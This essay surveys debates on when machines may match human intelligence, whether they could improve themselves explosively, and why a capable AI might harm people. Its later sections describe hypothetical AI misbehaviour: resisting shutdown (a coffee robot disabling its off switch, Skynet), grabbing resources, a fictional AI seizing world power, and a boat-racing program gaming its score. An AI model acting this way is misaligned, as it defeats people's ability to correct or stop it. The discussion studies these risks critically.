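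Finally, Kelly asked why humans might not already be at or near the maximum intelligence. He argued that temperature and speed have limits, so intelligence presumably does too. His own examples weaken this argument, because he says that calculators and search engines already exceed people in particular abilities. Computing hardware is also far from its limit, though more computing is not the same as more intelligence. Tegmark puts the limit set by the laws of physics at about 10^33 times the computing power of 2017, which would take over two centuries to reach if computing power doubled every two years.

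None of these objections shows that machines cannot match human intelligence. Only Penrose's would rule out a computer doing so, and few specialists accept it. However, the physicists' argument does not establish whether machines will succeed, or whether they would do so in 2029 or in 2500.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil expected a machine to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He predicted a "singularity" in 2045, when machine intelligence would so far exceed human intelligence that life would change beyond recognition. Many others who took the prospect seriously expected a longer wait. AI researchers tended to give later dates in surveys, and Kaku spoke of the end of the century.

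Kurzweil bases the dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Under this law, people use each generation of a technology to make the next, so the technology improves by a roughly constant percentage each year, or even faster, whereas most people expect it to improve by a constant amount. His main example is computing. If computing power doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years.

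The doubling time makes a great difference:

| Doubling time | Growth from 2017 to 2029 | Growth from 2017 to 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4,096 times | about 268 million times |
| 18 months | 256 times | about 416,000 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 16,384 times |

If a human-level machine needed 4,096 times the computing of 2017, yearly doubling would provide it in 2029 and two-yearly doubling only in 2041.

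Historically, the price of computation has halved closer to every two years than every year. Tegmark says it halved roughly every couple of years for over a century, and that computation has become a million million million times cheaper since his grandmothers were born. That is about 60 halvings, which would take 120 years at two years each. But the computing power available to an AI system can effectively grow faster than hardware improves, because companies can buy more machines and researchers can find methods that need less computation. This makes it hard to say which row of the table applies.

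Even knowing how fast computing grows would not show when machines will match human intelligence. Kelly could find no evidence that intelligence itself was growing exponentially, only that the resources people put into it were, and he asked Kurzweil for some. Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so exponential progress in those adds levels at a steady pace. He thought AI was "not that many levels away" from what the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, can do, and he was still comfortable with the 2029 date.

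Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an explosion, since the effort grows exponentially while the result climbs one step at a time. He was right, and this also changes how much the doubling time matters. Suppose each level needs ten times as much computing as the last. Yearly doubling would then add about 3.6 levels by 2029 and two-yearly doubling about 1.8, so a 64-fold difference in computing would produce only a twofold difference in progress. But the factor of ten is invented. Kurzweil did not say in his reply how much computing a level takes or how many levels remain, and the date depends on both.

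### Brooks's seven sins

Brooks thought this style of forecasting was mistaken. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) appeared on his blog on 7 September, and MIT Technology Review published a magazine version in October as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He had spent decades putting robots to work. In the opening essay of the series, *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, he described the machines that his company iRobot sent to the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. Human operators steered them by camera, and their AI did modest jobs such as drawing maps and finding the way back when the radio link failed. He said the humanoid robots that impressed audiences at public shows usually had about six people controlling them offstage. He thought that most of what well-meaning academics wrote about AI, "including from physicists and cosmologists", was completely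 wrong.

One of the sins Brooks describes is "exponentialism", the assumption that something that has been doubling will keep doubling. He had made this mistake himself. When he ran MIT's AI laboratory, he showed sponsors how the storage on an iPod costing up to $400 had grown from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 20 in 2003 and 160 in 2007. If it had kept doubling every year, it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPhone that year had 256. Once devices could hold anyone's music collection, people stopped paying for more storage.

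Moore's law, which concerns the number of components on a chip, lasted much longer, but Brooks noted in MIT Technology Review that its doubling time had stretched from one year to over two and that it was coming to an end. He considered deep learning a single event that took 30 years to develop. He wrote that other such events might follow, but that no law determines how often.

The iPod is a good warning against extending a line on a chart, but a poor model for AI. Its storage stopped growing because customers had as much as they needed. It is hard to see when a company or an army would decide that it had enough intelligence, and demand for AI computing has so far kept growing. Brooks's other reason why exponential growth can end, a physical limit, applies better to AI. He was also wrong about the near future when, in *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, he called the AI of the day a bubble that would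 soon burst or at least deflate.

Another mistake is to infer general competence from performance on one task. If a stranger says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that she also knows roughly how far a person can throw a Frisbee and whether a three-month-old baby can play. We are usually right, because people who can do the first usually know the other things too. An image-labelling program of 2017 could produce the same caption without any of this knowledge, or even a concept of a person. People who heard about the caption tended to assume that the program understood as much as a person who had written it.

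Words such as "learning" make the error more likely. Learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning the way around a city, and machine learning in 2017 was unlike either. Researchers had to prepare the data and adapt the program for each new kind of problem.

Brooks also complained about arguments that treat AGI as magic. When people told him that he did not understand how powerful it would be, he answered that nobody knew whether it could exist, so nobody could know what it would be able to do, and a claim about something with no known limits "can never be refuted". This is a fair complaint about some predictions, but it does not address the physicists' claim that such a machine is possible. If AGI's properties are unknown, Brooks also could not be confident that it was harmless or far away.

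His remaining points concern time. He quotes Roy Amara, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future, who said that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He adds that they forget that the world will have changed by then and how slowly new technology spreads. For example, new factories still used a type of controller from 1968, and Tesla was advertising for technicians who knew it on the day he was writing. But nearly all his examples of slow change are physical equipment. He acknowledges that new software costs almost nothing to distribute, and the AI systems that later became popular were software that people could use on the computers and phones they already had.

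In 2015 Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher and then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, likened worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. No one has set foot on Mars, and settlers would have generations to see overcrowding develop. A year earlier, Hawking and his co-authors had instead compared advanced AI to aliens already on their way. Each comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question of how long people have and how much warning they will get. Ng's advice not to worry is sound if people can solve the problem after they notice it but before it harms them, which depends on how hard the problem is as well as how far off the machines are.

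### What AlphaGo showed

Both sides claimed AlphaGo as evidence. Go has far too many possible continuations for a computer to check them all. According to Tegmark's explanation, recorded on sive.rs, DeepMind dealt with this by training one neural network to estimate the probability that White would win from any position and another to predict likely next moves. A more traditional search program then looked ahead through only the promising moves and chose the one leading to the strongest position. The training positions came from human games and from games AlphaGo played against a copy of itself. AlphaGo Zero, a successor DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games.

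In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one, about ten years sooner than top researchers had expected. Hawking called the win a sign "of what is to come". Tegmark thought AlphaGo had shown intuition and creativity, two qualities people had liked to think machines lacked.

Brooks considered AlphaGo a perfect example of people inferring competence from performance. He wrote that AlphaGo did not know it was playing a game, and that a small change in the rules would have defeated it, though a human player would have adapted.

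He was right about the program. A win at Go shows that a machine can search and judge positions in a game with fixed rules, complete information and a clear winner, where it can practise millions of times at no risk. Few of these conditions apply to running a business or looking after a child.

The stronger evidence for generality was an earlier DeepMind system that Tegmark saw in 2014. In *When Machines Run Amok*, a review of *Life 3.0*, Rose (2017) describes how the system played the arcade game Breakout hopelessly at first, then found a technique that none of its makers had thought of. It later learned 49 games and beat human testers at more than half. Brooks had said that every new kind of problem needed a specially built learning system, but this one method worked for dozens of games. They were all arcade games, though, and Rose thought they were a very long way from general intelligence.

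AlphaGo also showed that experts can be too pessimistic about dates, but one early success is a poor reason to expect another. Hawking had named self-driving cars alongside AlphaGo as a sign of what was to come, and Tegmark listed driving among the abilities that researchers were crossing off their list of things AI could not do. Optimists expected driverless cars too soon. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks counted only two companies running driverless taxis in the United States in summer 2026. The larger, Waymo, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and remote staff still gave its cars instructions when they got stuck.

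### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

Kurzweil's first date is now about three years away, and it looks much less eccentric than it did in 2017. Brooks wrote then that AGI research seemed stuck on problems of reasoning and common sense that were at least 50 years old. *Life 3.0* included a typical test, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence", and the program must identify who "they" are. Programs of the time did badly on such questions. Today's general-purpose models answer them easily, along with Brooks's questions about Frisbees, and can complete some tasks that take a skilled person hours.

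Brooks's warning still applies to these performances, since a model that passes a professional examination may fail at something that any person who passed it could do. But it applies somewhat less strongly than it did in 2017, when a program that did one thing well could usually do nothing else.

Robotics has advanced much more slowly. In a list of dated predictions published in January 2018, Brooks wrote that a robot able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, would appear no earlier than 2028. In 2026 he had still not seen a reliable demonstration of even one of these tasks. Nor had anyone shown a robot that could find its way around nearly all American homes, with their stairs and clutter.

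Brooks remains the clearest example of someone who expects human-level machines to take decades. He still gives 2030 as the earliest date for an AI system with a continuing existence at the level of a mouse, and 2048 for a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog. He thinks a robot that understands people the way a six-year-old does will not arrive before 2050.

Brooks's record is good on robots and cars, but it is weaker evidence about AI in general. A prediction that something will come "no earlier than" a certain year is right whether the thing comes late or never comes. His table has no predictions about programs that write software or prove theorems, where progress has been fastest. He did forecast that a conversational agent able to keep track of a long context would be in use by about 2025, a date that was only a little late. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks,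 2026) has a section headed "What Has Surprised Me, And That I Missed 8 Years Ago", and he now makes new ten-year forecasts on five subjects, including large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)" and doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. People do now disagree, and some say that the best models already qualify as AGI. By Marcus's own count, sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 had come true. His AGI prediction covers only 2026 and 2027, so it doesn't conflict with Kurzweil's prediction of 2029.

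The matter may still be unsettled in 2029, because AGI can mean different things. Kurzweil could turn out to be about right if it means software that does intellectual work as well as people, but his date will almost certainly be too early if it means a machine that can also look after itself and others in an ordinary house. Brooks has already had this problem with his own forecasts. When something arrives in a different form from the one people had promised, he wants to claim he was right to say it was further off, which he calls "hemming and hawing".

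## Whether machine intelligence could improve itself explosively

Kurzweil predicted a machine about as intelligent as a person by 2029. Musk feared one far more intelligent than that. It might follow within days or only after many more decades, depending on whether machine intelligence could improve itself explosively, an argument that dates from 1965.

### Good's argument

Irving John Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, called a machine ultraintelligent if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Step by step, his argument runs:

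1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Each better machine could design a better one in turn.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

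Good left step 4 unstated, and step 3 has a gap. A machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, closes the gap for machines that people designed. Such a machine is within the range of what people can design. Because it is a better designer than people are, it can go beyond that range and design something better than itself.

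Even with this repair, "unquestionably" is too strong. Each machine could be better than the last while the gains shrank from a half to a quarter to an eighth and so on, and their total would never exceed one. Chalmers makes the more careful claim that the conclusion holds if there are no "defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop, and he allows decades for each step beyond human level.

Good wanted the machine built early because he thought human survival depended on it. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his forecast that it would more probably than not arrive in the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Musk worried about that condition, which people often leave out when they quote the passage.

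The argument matters because it concerns how long people would have to correct a mistake. When OpenAI's boat-racing program spun in circles to collect points, its makers could see the fault and start again. If machines took decades to go from below human level to far above it, people could find a failure in one generation and repair it in the next, as they do with aircraft. If the rise took a few days, they might get no second attempt. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research group Forethought, adds that big jumps would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems, and that one misaligned system could corrupt all its successors. The Asilomar Principles single out self-improving systems for strict control.

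### Returns to intelligence

Let I be the intelligence of the best machines, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = c × I^p

Here c sets the initial pace, and p is the return to intelligence, or how much greater intelligence helps with the next improvement. When intelligence doubles, improvement becomes 1.41 times as fast if p = 0.5, twice as fast if p = 1 and four times as fast if p = 2.

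If c = 0.1 per year and intelligence starts at I = 1, then after t years it is (1 + 0.05t)² for p = 0.5, e^(0.1t) for p = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.1t) for p = 2.

| p | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10.00 | diverges |

With p = 2, intelligence passes every finite value before the tenth year is over. Any p above 1 eventually leads to divergence, but at p = 1.1 it takes a hundred years, and after ten years intelligence has reached only 2.87. The curves start close together, so someone who measured progress in the first five years would have trouble telling which curve they were on.

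Good's premises do not determine p. They require each machine to design a better one, which happens at every value in the table and even at p = 0, where intelligence rises by the same amount each year. His conclusion needs p to be above 1, or at least high enough for a very fast rise. The equation cannot supply this value, because p is one of its inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the best-known defenders of Good's argument, likewise calls the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

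Even a perfect record of past progress would not settle whether machine intelligence could improve itself explosively, unless people agreed on a scale for intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates this with chess. On the usual Elo rating, chess programs have improved by roughly the same amount each year, which corresponds to p = 0. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, defined by the odds of winning, so the same record also shows strength growing exponentially, which corresponds to p = 1.

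The infinity at p = 2 is an artifact of treating improvement as continuous. Real systems improve in steps, since each new one takes time to design, train and test. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into ten years, and finitely many finite gains have a finite sum. With one step a year, p = 2 gives 6.1 after ten years. This is not very reassuring, because the same rule gives more than 16,000 after fifteen.

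True divergence requires the time each step takes to shrink towards zero. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If machines double computer speeds and run on the computers they improve, the first doubling might take two years, the next one year and the next six months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process before then, though possibly far above the human level.

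### Tegmark's Prometheus story

Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* opens with the most vivid story from 2017 of an AI rapidly improving itself. A secret team in a technology company, the Omegas, builds an AI called Prometheus, which is worse than people at most things but very good at programming AI systems. The Omegas start it one morning, and by the end of the day it has redesigned itself so many times that they can use it to earn money. It does piecework on Amazon's online labour marketplace, then makes films, then invents products that the team sells through front companies. The profits pay for more computers. Eventually the Omegas use a media empire to gain political power and take control of the world.

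Tegmark offers this story as one way events might go, and it doesn't show that they are likely to. It depends almost entirely on the first day, when each redesign has to help a great deal with the next and each new version has to be ready within hours, without a long training run or new chips. If that is granted, the later stages are easier to believe. They develop an idea from the 2014 newspaper article, in which Tegmark, Hawking and their co-authors cited Good and imagined machines outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers and out-manipulating leaders.

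Tegmark got one detail right by having Prometheus begin as a programmer rather than a general intelligence. Writing software is one of the skills at which AI systems have since improved fastest.

### Chollet's objections and Yudkowsky's replies

François Chollet, the creator of Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" on 27 November 2017. Chollet lists it on his website with "Implausibility" instead of "impossibility". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage on 6 December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

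Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its situation. Octopus intelligence is suited to an octopus's life and human intelligence to a human's, so he concluded that improving the brain alone could not make a mind arbitrarily intelligent. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems.

Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that the real world does not contain all possible problems in equal measure, because it has regularities that a mind can learn. His example was an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the chance of another head as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule is useless for a fair coin, but it can be used to estimate the bias of any other coin from the flips alone. Minds also differ in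 how many environments they can cope with. Humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon, though evolution did not prepare them to live there. Aaronson also thought the theorem was too trivial to be useful for understanding the limits of AI.

His next argument, that people with extraordinarily high IQs do not take over the world, also failed. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains are built to nearly the same design, so the differences between them are weak evidence of what other designs could do. Similarly, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build a rocket doesn't show that humans can't build one.

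Chollet's claim about culture is more serious. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human intelligence, and most of what makes adults capable lies outside their heads, in books, tools and other people. Building a human-level AI is beyond any individual and will take civilisation a long time, and Chollet concluded that no single AI will be able to build a better one either. If he is right, Chalmers's repair of Good's argument fails, because a machine would have to be a better designer than the whole of civilisation, and it might surpass every living person without doing that.

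Yudkowsky thought that a machine might beat civilisation too, because people combine their efforts badly. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, once won a game against thousands of opponents who had four chess masters to lead them and an online forum for conferring. The analogy is weak, since AI research needs many experiments and thousands of people can run more of them than one person can. Yudkowsky argued more convincingly that people have to teach every newborn from the beginning, whereas a machine could copy what another machine knows. Today's models take in human culture without a human childhood, by learning from an enormous amount of human writing.

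Finally, Chollet argued that self-reinforcing processes are common and do not explode. Better robots build better robots, and investors with more money make more money, but eventually something else limits them. Science was his main example. He thought physics had advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, and he had argued in 2012 that scientific progress was linear although the resources put into it grew exponentially.

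Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed bureaucracy. He objected that world economic output has grown exponentially for a very long time because people find ways around bottlenecks. He also imagined running AI researchers' minds on computers a thousand times faster. The researchers would still wait for some experiments, so progress might be only 50 times faster, but that would still be a great change.

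These numbers partly support Chollet. If thinking 1,000 times faster makes progress 50 times faster, the exponent is log 50/log 1,000, or about 0.57. This is well below 1, so in the simple model faster thinking would not cause an explosion by itself. World output gives Yudkowsky little support either, because it grows by a few per cent a year, which is exponential but not explosive. However, his example also shows that the danger does not depend on divergence, because fifty years of AI research in a single year would leave a regulator hardly any time to react, whatever the value of p.

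### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky relied repeatedly on AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. Starting from random moves, it played about 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky asked why, if a program could overtake all human knowledge of Go like this, an "AGI Zero" couldn't overtake people at reasoning and science.

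The result is good evidence against part of Chollet's essay. At least in Go, a machine didn't need human culture and could play better than the best humans.

AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence for Good's argument. It had a feedback loop, since as it got stronger, it faced stronger opposition and had better games to learn from. But only its play improved. The learning method, which DeepMind's engineers had designed, did not change between the first day and the third. Good's argument depends on a machine that gets better at designing machines. Yudkowsky accepted this, and wrote that the program had improved without anything he would "remotely consider as seed AI", his term for a system that begins to redesign itself.

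AI research also lacks the quick, certain results of a Go game. A researcher with an idea for a better AI system may need weeks of expensive computing to learn whether it works. AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are therefore weak evidence of how long a machine would take to master AI research.

### AI systems doing AI research in 2026

In 2017 AI systems did almost no AI research, so nobody could test Good's argument directly. That has changed. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how its own work has changed, set off much of the recent discussion of "recursive self-improvement". According to the summary in *RSI Is the New AGI*, the company's Claude models write 80% of its code, up from under 5% before it released a preview of its coding tool, and each person produces about eight times as much code as before. Willison (2026) describes a chart OpenAI published of its researchers'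 spending on AI, in which the median researcher's daily bill rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August.

Both laboratories have a commercial interest in impressive figures, and these figures measure activity. Engineers can produce eight times as much code without making discoveries eight times as fast. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a system must help produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, and the gains must continue with each new system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes help with research from a sustained process that needs little human direction, which it treats as still uncertain.

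Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected estimates of how much AI raises productivity. Technical workers told METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about 4 times. These figures are self-reported, and the economists think that the upward trend is clear but the size of the effect is not. AI systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for a well-defined optimisation problem, but mostly fail at complex debugging. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such a system to a robot that helps to pick apples, and note that many observers think it picks only the low-hanging fruit.

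Cunningham and colleagues also estimated the strength of the feedback loop. They apply the idea behind the simple model to algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a system needs less computing to reach a given capability. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while the number of human researchers and the supply of computing stay fixed. This requires p to be above 1. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, p is well below 1, and steady progress has required more and more research.

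AI might be different because more efficient algorithms produce more capable systems, which help to find the next algorithms. The economists estimate that an efficiency gain of about 15% raises a system by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. On these figures, AI is speeding up AI research, but the acceleration would fade without more people or computing power. They also reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because even machines that did all the research might not cause one if new ideas became hard enough to find.

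The 15% threshold depends heavily on the assumption that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The economists also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. Putting this into their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the present 9%. But OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may well be growing faster than the economists assumed, which would raise the threshold again. The economists also think that the 9% has been rising.

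Even a loop above the threshold might run for only a short time. If building a system has two stages of equal cost and AI can improve only one of them, making that stage free would only halve the total cost. Experiments could be the stage that stays expensive. The economists cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Progress might also be confined to tasks whose results a computer can check, in which case AI systems could become superb at improving algorithms but remain much less impressive at running a business.

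Chollet's bottlenecks are therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that they are severe enough to prevent a dangerous rise in machine intelligence. METR (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". Its greatest uncertainty is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. The laboratories are best placed to measure this, but the economists found no public figures for the share of the laboratories' research spending that goes on running AI systems as researchers.

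## Whether the danger lies in goals, malice or self-awareness

A machine could quickly become far more intelligent than people and still do them no harm, so those who warned of danger also had to explain why it would harm them. Metz summarized Musk's fears as the idea that machines smarter than humans "could turn against us", but did not say why they would. In films the reason is usually malice. Kaku expected trouble once machines became self-aware. Russell, Bostrom and Tegmark thought that neither malice nor self-awareness was necessary, and that a capable machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous even if it felt nothing.

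### Kaku's tipping point

In *Today robots possess the intelligence of a beetle*, an extract from his book *The Future of Humanity*, Kaku sides with Zuckerberg in the short term and Musk in the long term. He expects AI to make society richer, make goods cheaper and better, and create new kinds of work in robotics. But he thinks self-awareness is the point at which robots go from useful to dangerous. Robots do not yet know that they are robots. One day they may form their own goals instead of accepting the ones programmers chose, and their interests may then diverge from ours. He thinks this could happen by the end of the century, though he adds that nobody knows.

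In an online question session reported in *Robots will need 'chipping' to stop murderous thoughts* (2018), he said that robots had "the intelligence of a bug" and could barely walk across a room. He expected them to become as smart as a mouse, then a rat, a cat, a dog and a monkey over the decades. By that point, near the end of the century, they might become dangerous and even replace humans, so he wanted to put "a chip in their brain to shut them off" if they had murderous thoughts. He had already said in a 2016 CNBC interview, quoted by Dixon (2016) in *How Likely Is a "Terminator" Future?*, that it was "way too early to run for the hills".

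Kaku measures consciousness by the number and kind of feedback loops that something uses to build a model of itself. A thermostat has one loop and a flower perhaps ten. Reptiles model their position in space, social animals model their place in a group, and humans also model the future. He defines self-awareness as the ability to place oneself in a model of the future that fits one's goal.

Kaku's theory puts the danger at roughly the human level, but his answer in the question session puts it at the level of a monkey. He writes that all animals live only in the present, so a monkey could not place itself in a model of the future, and a robot at a monkey's level would not be self-aware by his own definition. Perhaps he chose the earlier point to leave a safety margin.

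The ladder of animals has also turned out to be a poor warning system, because software has advanced much faster than robots. Someone waiting for a robot as agile as a monkey could miss the danger from software like Musk's imaginary share-trading program, which would not need a body.

### Russell's statement of the problem

Russell gave the best short version of the rival account in 2014, on the discussion site Edge. FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, quotes him at length. His main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". The quality of a decision here means the expected utility of its outcome, and a utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a score. Presumably a human designer writes the rule. Russell saw two problems:

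1. The rule may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down.
2. Any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to gain physical and computing resources, because these help it with its assigned task.

He explained the first problem with simple mathematics. If a system can affect n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is less than n, it will often push the others to extreme values because the variables are connected. For example, suppose a system divides 100 units of river water between a power station and a town, and its only objective is to maximise electricity. The town gets nothing, because any water it received would reduce the amount of electricity generated. This outcome doesn't require malice, only an objective that omits the town's need for water.

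Russell compared this to the genie in the lamp and to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He thought a very capable decision maker connected to the internet could have an irreversible effect on humanity. His statement became a standard one. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017) condenses it, and a survey asked AI researchers to rate it.

He wanted AI researchers to aim for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values" instead of pure intelligence. Nuclear fusion engineers treat containment as part of the job, and he thought AI researchers should treat alignment the same way. He did not conclude that research should stop, and he said no one in the field was calling for regulation of basic research.

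### Orthogonality and instrumental goals

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could devote itself to curing disease or to counting grains of sand. A machine clever enough to be dangerous would therefore not necessarily be wise enough to see that people matter. The thesis is plausible if intelligence means skill at reaching goals, as it does for Tegmark. Philosophers who think that any fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them reject it. The thesis is also only about what is possible, and doesn't show that engineers are likely to build a machine with a terrible goal.

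The second half of the argument comes from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Bostrom developed it further. Very different final goals share some intermediate steps. Whatever its goal, a machine will not reach it if it is switched off. Russell's slogan for this was that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A machine will also not reach its goal if somebody changes that goal. Money, computers and raw materials are useful for nearly any goal.

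Hawking used Omohundro's point in October 2015 when answering questions from the public on Reddit. Tegmark (2015) reprinted the exchange in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A biologist had objected that species compete for resources because natural selection made them that way, and that nobody would be breeding AI systems to compete. Hawking agreed that a designed machine could in principle have any goals. But he said an extremely intelligent one would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources as a step towards whatever goal it had, and this could cause problems "for humans whose resources get taken away".

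MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) goes much further than Hawking. It says that AI systems would not *want* to wipe people out but would do so because this is "the most effective way to satisfy almost any possible goal function". The argument so far shows only that more resources usually help. Taking them from people also has drawbacks and risks, and for a machine that depends on people for electricity and spare parts, killing them would be a very bad plan. MIRI's claim holds only if the machine is powerful enough to do without people and to defeat them easily.

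### The anthill

Hawking and Tegmark explained the argument with the same example in the same month. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, Tegmark asks the columnist David Pogue whether he would stamp on an ant for fun. Pogue says no. Tegmark then asks him to imagine running a hydroelectric plant that will bring green energy to a large region, and finding an anthill in the flood zone just before he turns the water on. The ants drown because their goals and his are not aligned and he is more powerful, not because anyone hates them. Hawking told the same story on Reddit and concluded that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence".

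Ants had no say in how humans came to be, but people will design the machines. Tegmark told the story because he wanted people to use this chance to design AI so that they don't end up like the ants. The story shows that indifference can kill, but not how likely engineers are to build an indifferent machine.

In Kaku's version, which he gave to CNBC, people building a ten-lane highway pave over an anthill because it is in the way, not because they hate ants. He introduced the analogy with the idea of the internet one day becoming self-aware. But the builders' self-awareness plays no part in what happens to the ants, since an automatic paving machine would flatten them too.

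### Why self-awareness is not needed

Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* makes the same point with machines that already exist. If a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car is conscious. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the relevant sense, because the simplest explanation of its path is that it aims at a target, and its lack of inner life makes it no less dangerous to the person it is chasing. The page also argues that a superintelligent program would not need a robot body, because with an internet connection it could make money and pay people to work for it without their knowing what the work was for.

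Kaku's own example of the worst case, the plot of *The Terminator*, supports this view. In his retelling, the military builds a computer network, Skynet, to remove the threat of nuclear war. Skynet becomes conscious, the frightened officers try to switch it off, and it sets out to destroy humanity. The plot would work just as well if Skynet were not conscious. A network already has a reason to act against the officers if its goal is to remove a threat and its model of the world predicts that they are about to stop it.

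That does require the machine to represent itself in some way, because it has to predict what will happen to its plans if the officers succeed. This may already be self-awareness by Kaku's definition, since the machine is placing itself in a model of the future that fits its goal. If so, he and Russell disagree less than it seems. They differ over where the bad goal comes from, since Kaku's robots become dangerous when they replace the goals their programmers gave them, while Russell's machine is dangerous because it keeps those goals. Someone who accepts Kaku's account will therefore look for signs of rebellion in a machine that may be doing precisely what its objective specifies.

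### LeCun: no drive to dominate unless someone builds it in

LeCun thinks that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave humans that drive, along with an instinct to survive. A machine would have neither unless its designers built them in, and he sees no reason they would.

The reply is that a machine could acquire something like a survival instinct without anyone building it in. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it disables its off switch, its chance of success rises from 99% to 100%. Because the robot has no other goal, nothing outweighs even this small gain.

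LeCun would have engineers add something that does outweigh it. He expects them to improve AI by trial and error, fixing problems as they appear, which is how most technology has become safe. He is right that nobody has to build a machine that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences. A machine also has much less reason to acquire resources for a small task, such as fetching one cup of coffee, than for an open-ended one, such as maximising profit. But his answer depends on engineers noticing each fault while they can still correct it, and people who work on such safeguards generally don't find them easy to design.

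### Pinker's objections

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made a similar point about evolution in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He argues that stories of robot conquest confuse intelligence with motivation. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes, and he thinks that a taste for dominating rivals belongs to one species of primate.

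Pinker's objection works against Hollywood's version of the danger but not against Bostrom's. If goals are separate from intelligence, a very intelligent machine can have a goal that is bad for people, which is what the orthogonality thesis says. So Pinker has in effect accepted one premise of the argument he is attacking. He doesn't discuss the other, that a machine might acquire power as a means to its goal even if it doesn't value power for its own sake.

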